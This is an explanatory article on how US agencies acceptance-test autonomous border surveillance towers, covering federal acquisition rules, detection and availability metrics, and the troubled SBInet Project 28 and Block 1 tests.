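# Acceptance testing of autonomous surveillance systems in government procurement

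## What acceptance testing is and how a US agency buys a surveillance system

Acceptance testing is the checking a buyer does before formally taking delivery of a product. In US government procurement, an acceptance test compares a delivered system with the requirements in its contract, and an official relies on the result when deciding whether the government takes the system and pays for it. The requirements for surveillance equipment are meant to reflect a job in the field, such as finding people who cross a desert at night, but they may not describe that job well.

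Border surveillance towers are the main case here. A tower carries radar and cameras and sends what they pick up to agents of the Border Patrol, which patrols the border between official crossing points. On an autonomous tower, software detects, classifies and tracks objects and alerts agents without anyone watching the feed. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), buys the towers.

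### What acceptance does to the government's rights

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchasing. Under its *Part 46* (2026), acceptance is the act by which an authorized representative assumes ownership of the goods for the government and ordinarily acknowledges that they conform to the contract. The contracting officer, the official who can bind the government to the contract, decides whether to accept. Title passes on acceptance, even if a surveillance tower has already stood on government land for weeks, unless the contract provides for an earlier date.

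Before acceptance, the standard clause for fixed-price goods, FAR's *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026), lets the government reject a tower that departs from the contract or make the contractor correct it at its own expense. The government can also charge the contractor for the retest. If the contractor does not act promptly, the government can hire someone else at the contractor's cost or terminate the contract for default. Acceptance ends most of these rights because the clause makes it "conclusive" except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and anything else the contract provides. If an exception applies, the government can still demand correction or replacement at no extra cost, or the return of a fair part of the price.

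The exception for latent defects is narrow. FAR defines a latent defect as one that exists at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not find. A crack inside a sealed radar housing might qualify, but a blind spot behind a ridge probably would not, since a tester could have walked behind the ridge. A summary of the case law by the law firm Cohen Seglias also cites rulings that a defect the government knew about at acceptance is not latent, even if a reasonable inspection would have missed it. An agency that finds a fault in testing and accepts the tower anyway, with no repair obligation in the contract, has probably lost its claim.

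The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) allows an agency to accept an imperfect tower. The contracting officer should ordinarily reject goods with a critical or major fault, but may accept them for reasons such as economy or urgency if technical staff advise that they are safe and will work as intended. The officer must then obtain a price reduction or something else of value. Under conditional acceptance, the contractor must finish the work by a set date, and the government should generally withhold at least enough money to cover the unfinished work. A warranty can also preserve the government's rights after acceptance, though FAR does not make warranties mandatory. A late notice of rejection can in some cases count as acceptance.

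When buying commercial products, the government must rely on the contractor's existing quality system instead of doing its own inspection and testing before the contractor offers the goods, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. FAR's *Part 46* (2025), the model text for a recent overhaul of the regulation, keeps that rule. But under FAR's *12.402 Acceptance* (2026), complex commercial products and critical uses may call for other procedures, which the contracting officer must write into the contract. An autonomous tower is complex on any ordinary reading, so the officer can require a real test. Whether one takes place depends on the officer's judgment and on what the technical staff ask for.

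### One tower, from need to deployment

Suppose agents keep losing track of groups of people in a twenty-mile valley. The Border Patrol first states the mission need, which is that it cannot see who is in the valley at night. If repairing cameras or adding patrols would close the gap, it should not buy a new system.

The operational requirements come next. They state what agents must be able to do, such as learn of a group early enough to reach it before it gets to the highway. User representatives are responsible for defining them. The program then picks a few as key performance parameters, which are important enough that failing one should stop or reopen the program. Detection range is a typical one for a surveillance system. If nobody can devise a test for a requirement, it should go back to its writers at this stage, when changing it only means revising a document.

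CBP's program office, the team that runs the purchase, then turns the requirements into a contract specification. For example, the requirement "reach the group before the highway" becomes "detect a walking adult at five miles". Technical staff prescribe the inspections and tests, and the contracting officer puts them in the contract. Any specification line that nobody can trace to an operational requirement should be rewritten before the contract is signed.

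Developmental testing follows. A 2019 review of testing at DHS by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this as work that contractors typically do in controlled settings such as laboratories, while the program manager plans and monitors it. A failure at this stage should lead to a redesign and another test, and failures cost the least here. The *Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2019) of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens air travelers, ranks the faults found in the government's own laboratory tests by severity. A fault stops the program if it could cause a death or block an essential capability, or if it damages an essential capability and has no known workaround. Faults with a workaround that users accept stop the program only if several cluster in the same part of the system, and annoyances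 go on a repair list.

The acceptance test comes next. TSA splits it into two stages, and the tower could follow the same pattern. The vendor first runs a factory test with a government witness. Once the unit passes, the government takes ownership and pays under the contract's terms. A government team later runs a site test where the machine will work. A vendor whose unit fails has 24 hours to diagnose and correct the fault before it must apply for a new test date. A tower that fails should stay the contractor's property.

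An operational test checks whether ordinary agents can do their job with the tower in the valley's weather and against people trying not to be seen. Actual users operate the system, and a test agent independent of the developer plans and manages the event. Failure should lead to repair and a retest, or to a review of whether the program makes sense. The deployment decision comes last, and senior DHS officials make it for large programs. A bad operational test result should keep the remaining towers from being deployed.

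The order of the last two tests matters. In the plan for SBInet, the tower program that DHS cancelled in 2011, the contractor was to perform the system acceptance test while the program office watched. The Border Patrol was to run its operational test, with support from an Army team, only after DHS had accepted the system, according to GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (2010). DHS would have received the best evidence of the system's usefulness after losing most of its right to reject it. The practices GAO listed in 2019 include involving end users in operational testing before final acceptance or full-rate production.

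### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Suppose the valley tower meets every requirement in its contract, but the testers only walked upright across open ground on a dry afternoon. Under those conditions, it detects a walking adult at five miles 95 times in 100, its camera has the required resolution, and its alerts reach the station within seconds.

The system is worthless in use. The groups follow a dry streambed where the radar cannot detect them. Alerts appear on a console at the station, and the agents who could respond are in trucks without a data signal. Cattle set off the alarm all night, and within a month the shift supervisor has muted it.

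None of this breaches the contract. Goods are nonconforming when they are defective in material or workmanship or do not meet contract requirements, and neither is true of this tower. The government therefore had no grounds to reject it and cannot use the latent-defect exception after acceptance. A failed operational test would justify buying no more of these towers, but it would not get the government a refund for this one.

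A sensible product can also fail a badly written requirement. In December 2016, the DHS test director rated a TSA passenger-screening technology not effective because it missed its requirement for passengers per hour. TSA changed the measure to items per hour, and in 2018 the director reassessed the existing data and confirmed that the technology met the new requirement. GAO cited this as an example of requirements that were untestable or unachievable, and that may be right. But an agency could also change a requirement just to let a failing product pass, so the reasons for any change need to be on record.

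### The four measures

Probability of detection is the share of real items of interest that the system reports under stated conditions. "Item of interest" is the Border Patrol's term for a person, vehicle or animal that a sensor should report. If 40 people walk through the tower's view and the tower reports 34, the probability of detection is 85 percent. The conditions matter because 85 percent at one mile in daylight is a poor guide to performance at four miles in rain. The false alarm rate is how many times per hour or day the system reports something that is not an item of interest.

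Detection software typically gives each moving object a score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the tower miss fewer people but report more cattle. In the invented example below, 40 people and 2,000 other moving objects pass in a day, agents want alerts only for the people, and each alert takes two minutes to check.

| Threshold | People reported | Probability of detection | False alarms per day | Alerts that are real | Time spent checking |
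|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28 of 40 | 70% | 10 | 74% | 1.3 hours |
| Middle | 34 of 40 | 85% | 50 | 40% | 2.8 hours |
| Low | 38 of 40 | 95% | 200 | 16% | 7.9 hours |

At the low threshold, one agent spends a whole shift checking alerts, and five out of six are false. A contract that requires 95 percent detection but sets no limit on false alarms gives the vendor a reason to choose that setting. The surroundings matter as much as the threshold does. On a quiet stretch with four crossers a day and the same cattle, fewer than one in fifty low-threshold alerts would be real. On a fenced test range with no cattle, the same setting would look close to perfect.

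Classification is the software's decision on what a detected object is, for example a person or a cow. It adds a second possible error after detection. If the tower detects 95 percent of people and correctly labels 90 percent of those, agents get a correct alert for 85.5 percent of people (0.95 × 0.90). A contract that lists the two rates separately can make the system look more reliable than it is.

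Operational availability is the share of time a system is working and usable, calculated as uptime divided by uptime plus downtime. A tower that runs for 30 days and is then down for three has an availability of 30/33, or about 91 percent. The repair itself may take only four hours, and the rest of the outage is spent waiting for a technician. Counting only the repair as downtime raises the figure above 99 percent, so the contract has to state which hours count. TSA's test policy lists time between critical failures, time to repair and availability as typical factors in judging whether a system suits field use. In this example, the first two look fine, at 30 days and four hours, but availability is poor.

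Availability is also the measure that a short acceptance test is least able to check. TSA's factory and site tests each last a day. If a tower breaks down at random about once every 30 days, it has about a 97 percent chance of finishing a one-day test without a fault. TSA's initial operational tests typically run 28 to 45 days, which gives such a fault time to appear. This weakness matters because, in the operational tests GAO reviewed, DHS programs most often failed the requirements for availability and for the frequency of critical failures.

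### The DHS decision events

Until late 2025, DHS ran its large purchases through a series of acquisition decision events. Major programs were generally those with a life-cycle cost of $300 million or more, and the department's Under Secretary for Management decided whether they could proceed. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) describes the process in force on September 30, 2025.

At event 2A a program presented a cost estimate and a preliminary baseline, which only its own agency had approved. At event 2B the department approved the program baseline, the set of cost, schedule and performance goals it would use to judge the program. Each goal had a target and a threshold, which was the worst acceptable value. The performance goals were usually the key performance parameters. An intermediate event, 2C, could allow a limited purchase. Event 3 was the decision on full-rate production, and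 programs typically completed operational testing to support it.

A program that missed a threshold, or expected to, had to report the cause. Unless DHS treated the miss as an administrative matter, the program was in breach and needed a plan to recover, set new goals or undergo a department-led review. DHS decided to dissolve the office that made that decision, Program Accountability and Risk Management, in October 2025. The option to set new goals weakened the baseline as a standard. Of 19 programs with approved baselines, 15 had revised them at least once and 11 at least three times, which largely explains how 18 of the 19 could be meeting their current goals. CBP's Integrated Surveillance Towers program had no department-approved baseline because it had not reached the stage that required one.

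The department's test and evaluation office checked the test results. Its director approved the independent test agents, the overall test plans and the plans for operational tests, then wrote a letter assessing the results before the major decisions. According to slides from a 2017 talk by the director, hosted by the defense-industry association NDIA, the office's authority covered developmental testing but not the contractor's own test activities.

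Between August 2010 and December 2018 the director issued 49 rated letters, 20 of them unfavorable. A system could miss a key performance parameter and still get a favorable letter, because the rating "effective with limitations" allowed this if the system improved operations. GAO matched the letters with 38 decisions by DHS leaders, who usually let the program proceed. In 26 of the 38 cases they set conditions or ordered fixes. In 2011, for example, DHS capped a purchase of baggage scanners at 28 until a further test, which the scanners passed with limitations. GAO also described one program that leaders paused after an unfavorable letter. This record suggests that the office could delay programs and get faults repaired, but seldom stopped a program.

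Decision events suit equipment that stays the same after its test. Learned software, which gets its rules from example data rather than an engineer's equations, differs from radar hardware because its errors depend on the data it receives. A classifier that does well on summer footage may fail to recognize people wrapped in blankets in winter. An update after acceptance can also change the software's behavior on every tower at once.

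A fault introduced by an update did not exist at acceptance, so it is not a latent defect, and the government has only the rights its contract provides on updates. For commercial products, the standard clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires the government to use its rights after acceptance before any substantial change in the item's condition, unless the defect caused the change. A vendor could argue that months of updates amount to such a change. When an algorithm on TSA's screening machines changes before an operational test, the agency's acceptance team essentially repeats the one-day site test.

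## Project 28, the SBInet prototype of 2006 to 2008

### The system before SBInet

The Border Patrol was already watching parts of the border remotely when DHS ordered SBInet. Its Integrated Surveillance Intelligence System (ISIS) received its first funding in fiscal year 1997 under the Immigration and Naturalization Service, the Border Patrol's parent agency before DHS existed. By 2005 ISIS had cost more than $429 million. It had cameras at 255 sites and over 11,000 sensors, buried along the northern and southwestern borders, that detected vibration or metal. A computer system logged each sensor alert for a dispatcher.

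In 1999 the head of the immigration service told Congress that a camera would automatically turn toward a triggered sensor. The cameras never did this. Neither the camera contract nor the alert software contract required it, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005). Dispatchers had to choose a camera and steer it by hand. At one location a single dispatcher ran the radio, handled the sensor alerts and watched 32 cameras.

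The inspectors collected every alert from five days in April and May 2005. In three southwestern sectors, the sensors produced 29,710 alerts, about one every 44 seconds in each sector, which led to 252 apprehensions. Agents never established the cause of 62 percent of the alerts, because the dispatcher could not pass on the alert in time, nobody was free to respond, or the agent arrived too late. More than 90 percent of the alerts they could explain were caused by something other than an illegal crossing, such as local traffic, a train or an animal. These percentages are rough because sectors recorded outcomes differently. The count of alerts is more reliable because the software logged them automatically.

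ISIS also had almost no working acceptance step. A Border Patrol manager was supposed to accept the work by certifying each invoice before the General Services Administration (GSA) paid the contractor. For six installation orders that the inspectors sampled, GSA paid 58 invoices with no certification on file. In August 2005, almost a year after the purchasing agreement had expired, 168 camera sites were still unfinished.

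### What Boeing agreed to build

DHS halted a planned successor to ISIS in 2005 and launched the Secure Border Initiative that November, with SBInet as its technology program. CBP chose Boeing as prime contractor in September 2006. Each bidder had to propose a first task, and Boeing's was Project 28, which would cover 28 miles of border near Sasabe, Arizona. CBP ordered it in October 2006 at a firm fixed price of $20.6 million, for delivery on June 13, 2007.

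Boeing was to supply nine movable towers with radar and cameras, ground sensors, and laptops mounted in agents' vehicles. Software called the common operating picture would combine the data and display it in a command center and in the vehicles. When a radar picked up movement, an operator would point a camera at it, decide whether it was a person and send the nearest agent. The radars and cameras were commercial products, and the hard part was making them work together, which ISIS had also failed to do.

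Boeing put up the towers on time. On June 7, 2007, officials told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the whole project was on schedule, but the next day the committee received a letter saying that it was not. The committee's chairman brought up the missed date again at a hearing that October (Thompson 2007, *The Future of Border Security*).

### From refusal to final acceptance

Boeing sent CBP a first plan for corrections on June 26. CBP concluded in July that the system did not meet the contract and formally refused it in August. Boeing submitted further plans in September and November. Meanwhile, CBP withheld payment, as Nextgov's *No SBInet payment for Boeing until system is usable* (2007) reported in December, after the last round of tests before the acceptance decision.

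On December 7, CBP conditionally accepted Project 28 with 53 open items. Agents began operating the towers while Boeing worked on these items. Boeing had until January 11 to analyze the video signals, the radar data and the timing of all the components. The last serious item was a flicker in the infrared cameras, which Boeing traced to the towers' electrical grounding and corrected in late January. CBP waived four items it considered minor. In return for the waived items and the delay, Boeing gave CBP a $2.2 million credit for maintenance and support. CBP gave final acceptance on February 21, 2008, eight months late, and Boeing (2008) announced it the next day.

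Conditional acceptance had advantages. Agents found faults by using the equipment, and Boeing had a reason to fix them. Boeing told Congress that it had spent more than twice the contract price, while the government's cost stayed at $20.6 million less the credit. Greg Giddens, who directed the Secure Border Initiative, contrasted this with ISIS, saying CBP had seen that Project 28 fell short and had declined to accept it. The uncertified ISIS invoices support his contrast.

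But under conditional acceptance, final acceptance depends on whether the contractor has fixed a list of problems rather than on whether the system does its job. GAO found that in February 2008 the Border Patrol still had trouble with camera images beyond 5 kilometers, about half the distance it expected. CBP gave final acceptance anyway. Because it knew of the problem, it could hardly have claimed a latent defect later.

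CBP had also weakened its own position by giving Boeing two new orders on the day of conditional acceptance, one for $64.5 million to develop the next version of the software and one for $8 million to maintain Project 28. Together they were worth three and a half times as much as Project 28, which Boeing had not yet finished. Thompson objected to the orders at a hearing on February 27, 2008 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Project 28*, 2008), but Richard Stana, who led GAO's work on the program, thought the agency could manage the risk if it applied what it had learned from the first version.

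### The faults, and the tests that should have found them

Rain set off the new radars. Stana told the committee that agents had also heard of radars picking up mesquite leaves. A radar detects anything that moves and reflects its signal, so its software has to filter out weather and vegetation. The right test was a developmental trial of one radar at Sasabe that counted false alarms per day and lasted long enough to include wind and rain. Representative Mark Souder pointed out that the military had already encountered radar clutter, sand and high winds overseas.

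Radar information also took too long to appear in the command center. CBP later blamed serious limitations on the towers' satellite links, which added delay and carried too little data. Such links commonly use satellites in high orbit, which add about a quarter of a second each way. An operator steering a camera over one would wait half a second to see the result, plus any software delay, making it hard to keep a walking person in a narrow view. A laboratory test with a real or simulated satellite link, and a time limit from detection to display, would have shown the problem before Boeing put up a tower.

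The software was a poor choice. Boeing had selected a commercial product for dispatching police and other emergency services, which was not designed to process a stream of data from radars, cameras and sensors. Program officials told GAO that Boeing made the choice after early conversations with Border Patrol officials. An integration test, which checks whether separately made parts work together, should have revealed this mismatch too.

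Boeing ran no integration test before going into the field. Program officials told GAO that the eight-month schedule left no time for one. Roger Krone, the Boeing executive responsible for SBInet, told the committee that the company had underestimated the work and ended up integrating the parts in Tucson. The acceptance test therefore had to serve as the first integration test, at a stage when even adjusting a radar required lowering a tower.

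Testers could have found the camera's short range with a simple test, by placing a person 10 kilometers from a single camera and looking at the picture. The infrared flicker was harder to find this way because faulty grounding may appear only once a tower is standing, so the installed tower was the right place to test for it. CBP held back final acceptance until Boeing had fixed the flicker.

Agents had to operate the vehicle laptops with a stylus, which was impractical while driving, and the mounts rattled so much on rough ground that the laptops were hard to use and prone to break. The laptops would probably have passed any test against a specification, but an agent driving on a dirt road could have found both problems in an afternoon. Limited user tests, in which real users try a system early and on a small scale, are meant to catch such problems.

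### Who wrote the requirements

Boeing wrote Project 28's operating requirements from the task order, with minimal input from agents. David Aguilar, the chief of the Border Patrol, told the committee that this was one of the first things he had asked about. He said the contract process did not allow agents to deal with Boeing, and "even at my level, we couldn't engage with Boeing."

Giddens gave a softer account, saying that Border Patrol staff had helped choose the contractor and given some input in reviews, but that CBP could not direct Boeing's design under a firm fixed price. A contractor can ask for more money when the buyer changes a fixed-price order, so a buyer who wants to hold the price does have a reason not to ask for changes. Krone refused to use the contract as an excuse and said Boeing should have gone to the agents itself. When Boeing's engineers finally sat beside agents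 in the summer of 2007, they learned that the agents wanted different ways to control and focus the cameras and to track suspects, and Boeing added them.

A fixed price does not stop an agency from asking users what they need before it signs a contract. From October 2006 to June 2007, almost exactly the months in which Boeing was building Project 28, CBP consulted Border Patrol users in workshops on the requirements for the later SBInet system. GAO described that work as separate from Project 28. The Project 28 system, which covered 28 miles of border, was designed largely without users' input.

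### The 95 percent standard

Stana read the committee a passage from the contract documents that required the contractor to meet a set of standards, one of which was that CBP could detect 95 percent of all border entries, plus or minus 5 percent. Giddens replied that this was a goal for the finished SBInet and had never been a condition for accepting Project 28. Stana agreed that it was not a condition by the end, but said the documents showed a change around September 10, 2007, when Boeing told CBP that it would not follow some of the acceptance criteria.

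The legal question is hard to settle from this exchange because each man read the same order differently. As for the facts, nobody knew the detection rate. Aguilar said that the Border Patrol had no means of measuring it. Krone said that the components met their specifications but that Boeing had no method for measuring the whole system against the 95 percent figure. Giddens said that CBP had left such formal testing until after final acceptance and expected results in two or three months.

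The detection rate for real crossers is difficult to measure because nobody can count the people a system misses. But an agency can send its own staff across on planned routes and count how many the system reports. If each crossing is a fair and independent trial, 29 detections in a row support, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above 90 percent, the bottom of the range in the order. The result would hold only for those routes and that weather, but it would have been far better than no figure. Aguilar agreed with Thompson that a rate below 95 percent put agents at risk.

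Acceptance meant that Boeing had done what CBP by then understood the order to require. DHS said the system met the contract, but program and Border Patrol officials told GAO that it did not fully meet their expectations and that they would replace most of it. Operational testing came after final acceptance, and officials planned to use the results only for later versions.

### The defense that it was a demonstration

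In a reply to critics published by Government Technology, the DHS press secretary said that Project 28 was a prototype that had achieved its objective and had already helped agents find and apprehend more than 2,000 people since December. Boeing gave the same figure for a longer period, September 2007 to February 2008. Neither figure measures how many people crossed unseen, or how many of the apprehensions agents would have made without the system.

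The record gives this defense some support. CBP had asked bidders for a task that would show whether their approach was feasible. Even Stana accepted that Boeing had met the order's requirement to provide a test bed, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS puts brake on SBInet border fence*. Agents told GAO that the system was not optimal but gave them better cameras and radars than they had before. The trouble also stopped CBP from building more of the same towers, as it had considered doing.

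But the order called for more than a demonstration, requiring the detection, identification and classification capabilities needed to control at least those 28 miles. Boeing guaranteed the parts for a year, and CBP planned to train 728 operators, which would be unusual for a trial. Stana's interpretation seems the most convincing. In his view, the order was always meant both to test a concept and to leave behind a working system, and the emphasis shifted to the test after Boeing missed its deadline. Jayson Ahern, CBP's deputy commissioner, conceded that there had been confusion within the agency about the order's purpose.

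Project 28 also fell short as a demonstration. Ahern wrote in his testimony that the project was meant to show that Boeing's solution was feasible and to establish baseline performance against SBInet's targets. He said the project had achieved its objective, but CBP had not yet begun the formal tests that would establish the baseline.

CBP kept little of the equipment. It replaced the dispatch software with a version built on the government's battle-management system and planned to replace the satellite links with microwave ones. It ended training after retraining 312 operators. That September, GAO reported that the first version of the next system left out the vehicle terminals because their wireless network would not be ready. In 2010 the department's chief information officer judged that Project 28 could not be scaled up to a national system, in a review quoted by the Electronic Frontier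 Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the towers.

Project 28 led to changes that outlasted its hardware. Boeing built a laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama, to test the parts together before installing them, and agents joined the design work. These changes were useful, but an agency should not need a $20.6 million project to learn that they were needed. The Inspector General had told CBP in December 2005, ten months before it ordered Project 28, to make sure that its next surveillance equipment could be integrated. CBP also did not keep the 95 percent goal. In June 2010, the year before DHS cancelled SBInet, GAO told Congress that the program had relaxed its standard so far that a system could pass while identifying fewer than half of the items of interest crossing the border.

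## The SBInet tests at Tucson and Ajo, 2008 to 2011

After Project 28, CBP ordered a redesigned SBInet, called Block 1, for two stretches of the Arizona border. The Tucson site included 23 of Project 28's 28 miles, where new towers would replace the old ones, and the Ajo site lay to the west. Together they covered 53 miles of a southern border nearly 2,000 miles long. Boeing remained the contractor. Project 28 had a fixed price, but CBP now reimbursed Boeing's costs on most of the work and added a fee, so a failed test would cost the government more than it cost Boeing.

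CBP also planned far more testing than it had before. GAO later reviewed every procedure that testers carried out in the main 2008 tests, including their handwritten changes. It published its findings in January 2010, giving SBInet a more detailed public record than most surveillance purchases have.

### The planned sequence

Boeing first checked informally, without a government witness, whether the commercial radars, cameras and other parts matched their makers' descriptions. CBP then planned seven formal tests.

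| Test | What it should establish | Who runs it | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The parts exchange data properly | Boeing, with the program office watching | June to October 2008 |
| Component qualification | Each part meets its own requirements | Boeing, with the program office watching | October to December 2008, retests to September 2009 |
| System qualification | The design meets the requirements for the whole system | Boeing, with the program office watching | December 2008 to January 2009, retests still running that October |
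| User assessment | Agents find problems before deployment | Border Patrol, with an Army team observing | March 27 to April 3, 2009 |
| System acceptance | The installed system matches the design and works on site | Boeing, with the program office watching | Planned for December 2009 at Tucson, then delayed |
| Operational test | The system meets its key performance parameters in the field | Border Patrol, with Army support | October and November 2010 at Tucson |
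| Follow-on operational test | Later changes have not harmed the system | Army team | Planned for after the operational test |

GAO thought the plan sound because each test was broader than the one before it. The guidance GAO applied calls for testing individual parts first, so that faults are easier to locate. If a radar and a display each work alone but the display stays blank when engineers connect them, the fault is probably in the connection.

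Boeing began integration testing in June 2008, before the program office had tested the individual components for the first sites. GAO warned about this in September. If a display went blank, engineers had to consider the radar, the unit that collects the tower's data, the microwave link and the software as possible causes. CBP later replied that it had run the integration and component tests in parallel, which is a fair description of the autumn of 2008 but not of June.

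### Plans that left gaps

Boeing wrote the test plans and the program office reviewed them. The government waived its review period for one plan, so the program office did not read it before the test. Another contractor, hired in 2008 to check the testing independently, found major deficiencies in the plans.

Some requirements had no proper test. The plan for the network and security center, which monitors the system's equipment and protects it from attack, matched 28 of 100 requirements to the wrong test. The plan for the remote terminal unit, which collects data from a tower's sensors, left 6 of 365 requirements with no test. Gaps like these make the results look better than they are, because the results leave out any failure to meet an untested requirement.

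None of the ten test plans that GAO reviewed described any risks to the testing other than those to participants' safety. Boeing tested the network center on an unsecured laboratory network that did not resemble the one the center would use in the field. Program officials knew of the risk, but the plan did not mention it.

GAO also drew a random sample of 60 of the 251 component test cases, which are the written instructions for individual tests. Nearly all gave the steps and the expected result, but only about a third listed the inputs, such as the data fed into the equipment, and just over a third fully described the set-up. Without these details, engineers may be unable to repeat a failed test to find the cause. The independent checker found that Boeing had to redo several failed tests of the remote terminal unit for which nobody had recorded how to configure the unit at the start.

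### Procedures rewritten during the test

Boeing's testers changed the written procedure in all 12 system qualification tests and in 211 of the 299 component tests they ran, or 72 percent of the tests overall.

Many of these changes were harmless, such as correcting the color of an indicator light or adding a step to click "OK". Others changed the substance of the test. In one network center test, testers replaced four verification steps with two handwritten pages of new ones. They rewrote the whole procedure for showing that the remote terminal unit could install software updates. In another test of that unit, they crossed out a step confirming that it had received sensor detections and wrote that the sensors had not been tested, so the requirement remained unproven.

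The program office had no written process for changes to test procedures. Officials told GAO that they "have an understanding" with Boeing that testers could correct typing errors, insert missing steps or make technical adjustments. Boeing's testers, Boeing's quality officer and a government witness had to approve each change first, and GAO found that they generally did so. But two of the three approvals came from the company whose system was being tested, and the understanding did not clearly distinguish technical adjustments from changes that made a test easier.

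In April 2009, the program office complained to Boeing in writing that the system qualification tests had needed significant rework while they were running, and that the changes appeared designed to pass the test rather than to qualify the system.

CBP later conceded there had been too many changes, but said that those made during system qualification were largely procedural and did not affect what the tests verified. The 72 percent figure does not show whether CBP was right, because a corrected typing error and a rewritten test count equally toward it. The program office's letter is better evidence because the office's staff had watched the tests and had little reason to embarrass their own program.

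### How a change can empty a test

The independent checker reported similar changes in the component tests. In one test of the remote terminal unit, testers shortened the radar scan and limited it to a small spot chosen in advance. They ignored everything outside that spot and recorded a pass.

An invented example shows how the same change would affect a test of the radar itself. Suppose a radar must detect 90 percent of people walking anywhere in a valley. Testers send 20 people across at randomly chosen places, and the radar passes if it detects at least 18. A good radar, which detects 95 percent of walkers everywhere, passes about 92 times in 100. A bad radar detects 98 percent of walkers on the flat quarter of the valley but only half of those in the hills. It detects 62 percent overall and passes less than once in 100 tries. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the radar is good.

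Now the testers move all 20 walkers to the flat ground. The good radar still passes 92 times in 100, but the bad one passes 99 times. A pass no longer gives the buyer any reason to think the radar is good, even though every entry in the test log is accurate.

Cutting the scanning time hides false alarms in the same way. A radar that produces 200 false alarms a day would produce one or two in a ten-minute test.

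A tester who finds a mistake in a test procedure has to correct it. The corrected test is still useful as evidence if the record gives the reason for the change and someone with no stake in the result confirms that a bad system could still fail.

### A growing list of defects

From March 2008 to July 2009, the program recorded 1,333 defects in Block 1, about 78 a month. GAO charted the number of unfixed defects, which generally rose over this period, into the hundreds, because testers were finding defects faster than Boeing was fixing them.

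As a system nears readiness, this curve normally turns down. Testers tend to find the common faults early, so new ones become rarer and repairs catch up. If the curve keeps climbing, testers may still be finding new faults quickly, repairs may be too slow, or repairs may be creating new faults. Any of these is a reason to delay acceptance. Yet in July 2009 CBP still planned to accept the Tucson system in February 2010.

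The curve is imperfect evidence. Some of its rise reflects more thorough testing, because each new kind of test exercises parts of the system for the first time. The curve also gives a scratched panel the same weight as a failed radar.

The program office left it to Boeing to sort the defects by severity, but Boeing regularly assigned priorities only to software defects. About 60 percent of all the defects (801) had no priority, so nobody could say how many of the open ones would stop a Border Patrol agent from doing the job.

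Five problems were serious enough to reach the DHS Acquisition Review Board, the senior officials who decided whether large programs could proceed. A circuit breaker tripped when the radar dish turned too far, operators' workstations crashed, towers swayed too much in bad weather, camera images were blurred, and bad weather filled the radar with false detections. Rain had also set off the radars in Project 28. In February 2009 the board postponed installation of equipment on the Tucson towers.

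By May, program officials had told the board that they had fixed or worked around all five problems, and installation resumed. The workaround for the circuit breaker was software that let staff reset it remotely instead of driving to the tower, but this did not remove the cause. The radar still had power spikes, and its dish sometimes sped up unexpectedly and disabled the system. Program officials called Boeing's first attempts to find the cause flawed and inadequate, though they said its work improved later. These radar problems delayed the system retests by about four months.

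### What agents found in eight days

In the user assessment, Border Patrol agents tried Block 1 at a test site in the spring of 2009. They compared it with Project 28 and with the Mobile Surveillance System, a truck carrying a radar and cameras. The weather was favorable.

The agents considered the new display software a significant improvement on both, but they were much less impressed with the sensors. Block 1's cameras had half the range of the truck's and significantly less than Project 28's. According to GAO's May 2010 report, the daytime cameras could not usefully identify a person beyond 5 kilometers, although the requirement was 10. The laser that measured the distance to a target worked to less than 2 kilometers, also against a requirement of 10.

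Program officials attributed some of the complaints to agents' unfamiliarity with the system. The Border Patrol replied that the agents had used the truck, Project 28 or both, and had received two days of training. Inexperience might explain trouble with a menu, but it is a weak explanation for the laser's range, which was a fifth of the required distance.

Officials also said they already knew about many of the limitations and were working on them. Other tests had found that the radar reached at most 10 kilometers, half the required 20, so on open ground it could cover at most a quarter of the required area. The program planned to respond to all three shortfalls with formal exceptions to the requirements.

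### Lowering the requirements

CBP had started with 106 operational requirements for Block 1, of which it assigned 69 to the first two sites. Engineers broke these down into 97 requirements for the whole system and then into 1,286 for its components. Between October 2008 and September 2009, the number of component requirements fell to 880.

The program first dropped 281 requirements for communications, network operations and network security. It attributed many of these cuts to using an existing DHS network instead of a new one designed by Boeing, a choice GAO considered sensible. Other dropped requirements were duplicates or badly written. But the program also dropped a requirement that no single hardware or software failure should stop the system from detecting border crossings.

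Deviations and waivers set aside another 125 requirements. A deviation lets the contractor deliver something that temporarily misses a requirement, with the expectation of a later fix, while a waiver excuses the failure permanently. Some of these requirements deserved to be dropped, such as an untestable one that future additions to a tower have no impact on cost or schedule. Others covered central functions. The ground sensors were supposed to tell people, vehicles and animals apart but could only detect possible vehicles. The radar was supposed to distinguish people from vehicles but could not.

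In November 2008, while the component tests were under way, the program office also lowered the thresholds of all three key performance parameters.

| Parameter | Earlier threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting items of interest | 95% | 70% |
| Identifying them as a person, a vehicle or something else | 95% | 70% |
| Operational availability | 95% | 85% |

GAO warned that under these thresholds the system could pass while identifying "less than 50 percent" of the items of interest that crossed. The system had to detect 70 percent of them and identify 70 percent of those detected, or 49 percent overall. Press and political summaries can easily misstate this as a requirement to detect only half of all crossers, but the detection threshold was 70 percent. Under the old thresholds, the combined figure would have been about 90 percent.

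The lower availability threshold raised the permitted downtime from about 18 days a year to about 55, not counting planned maintenance. If the other two rates apply only while the system is running, and people cross evenly through the year, the system could pass while identifying about 42 percent of them, compared with about 86 percent under the old thresholds.

The director of the Secure Border Initiative said the program had set the original thresholds with a limited understanding of what agents needed, and he expected to adjust them again once agents had used Block 1. His explanation is plausible, since nobody had measured a detection rate in Project 28, and 95 percent may never have been realistic for a radar in rugged terrain. An agency that learns its threshold is unrealistic should change it.

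An agency that lowers a performance requirement should be able to explain why the new level is enough, but CBP had no such explanation. GAO found that CBP had not defined, in words or figures, the benefits it expected from Block 1. Program officials agreed that the new levels fell short of expectations.

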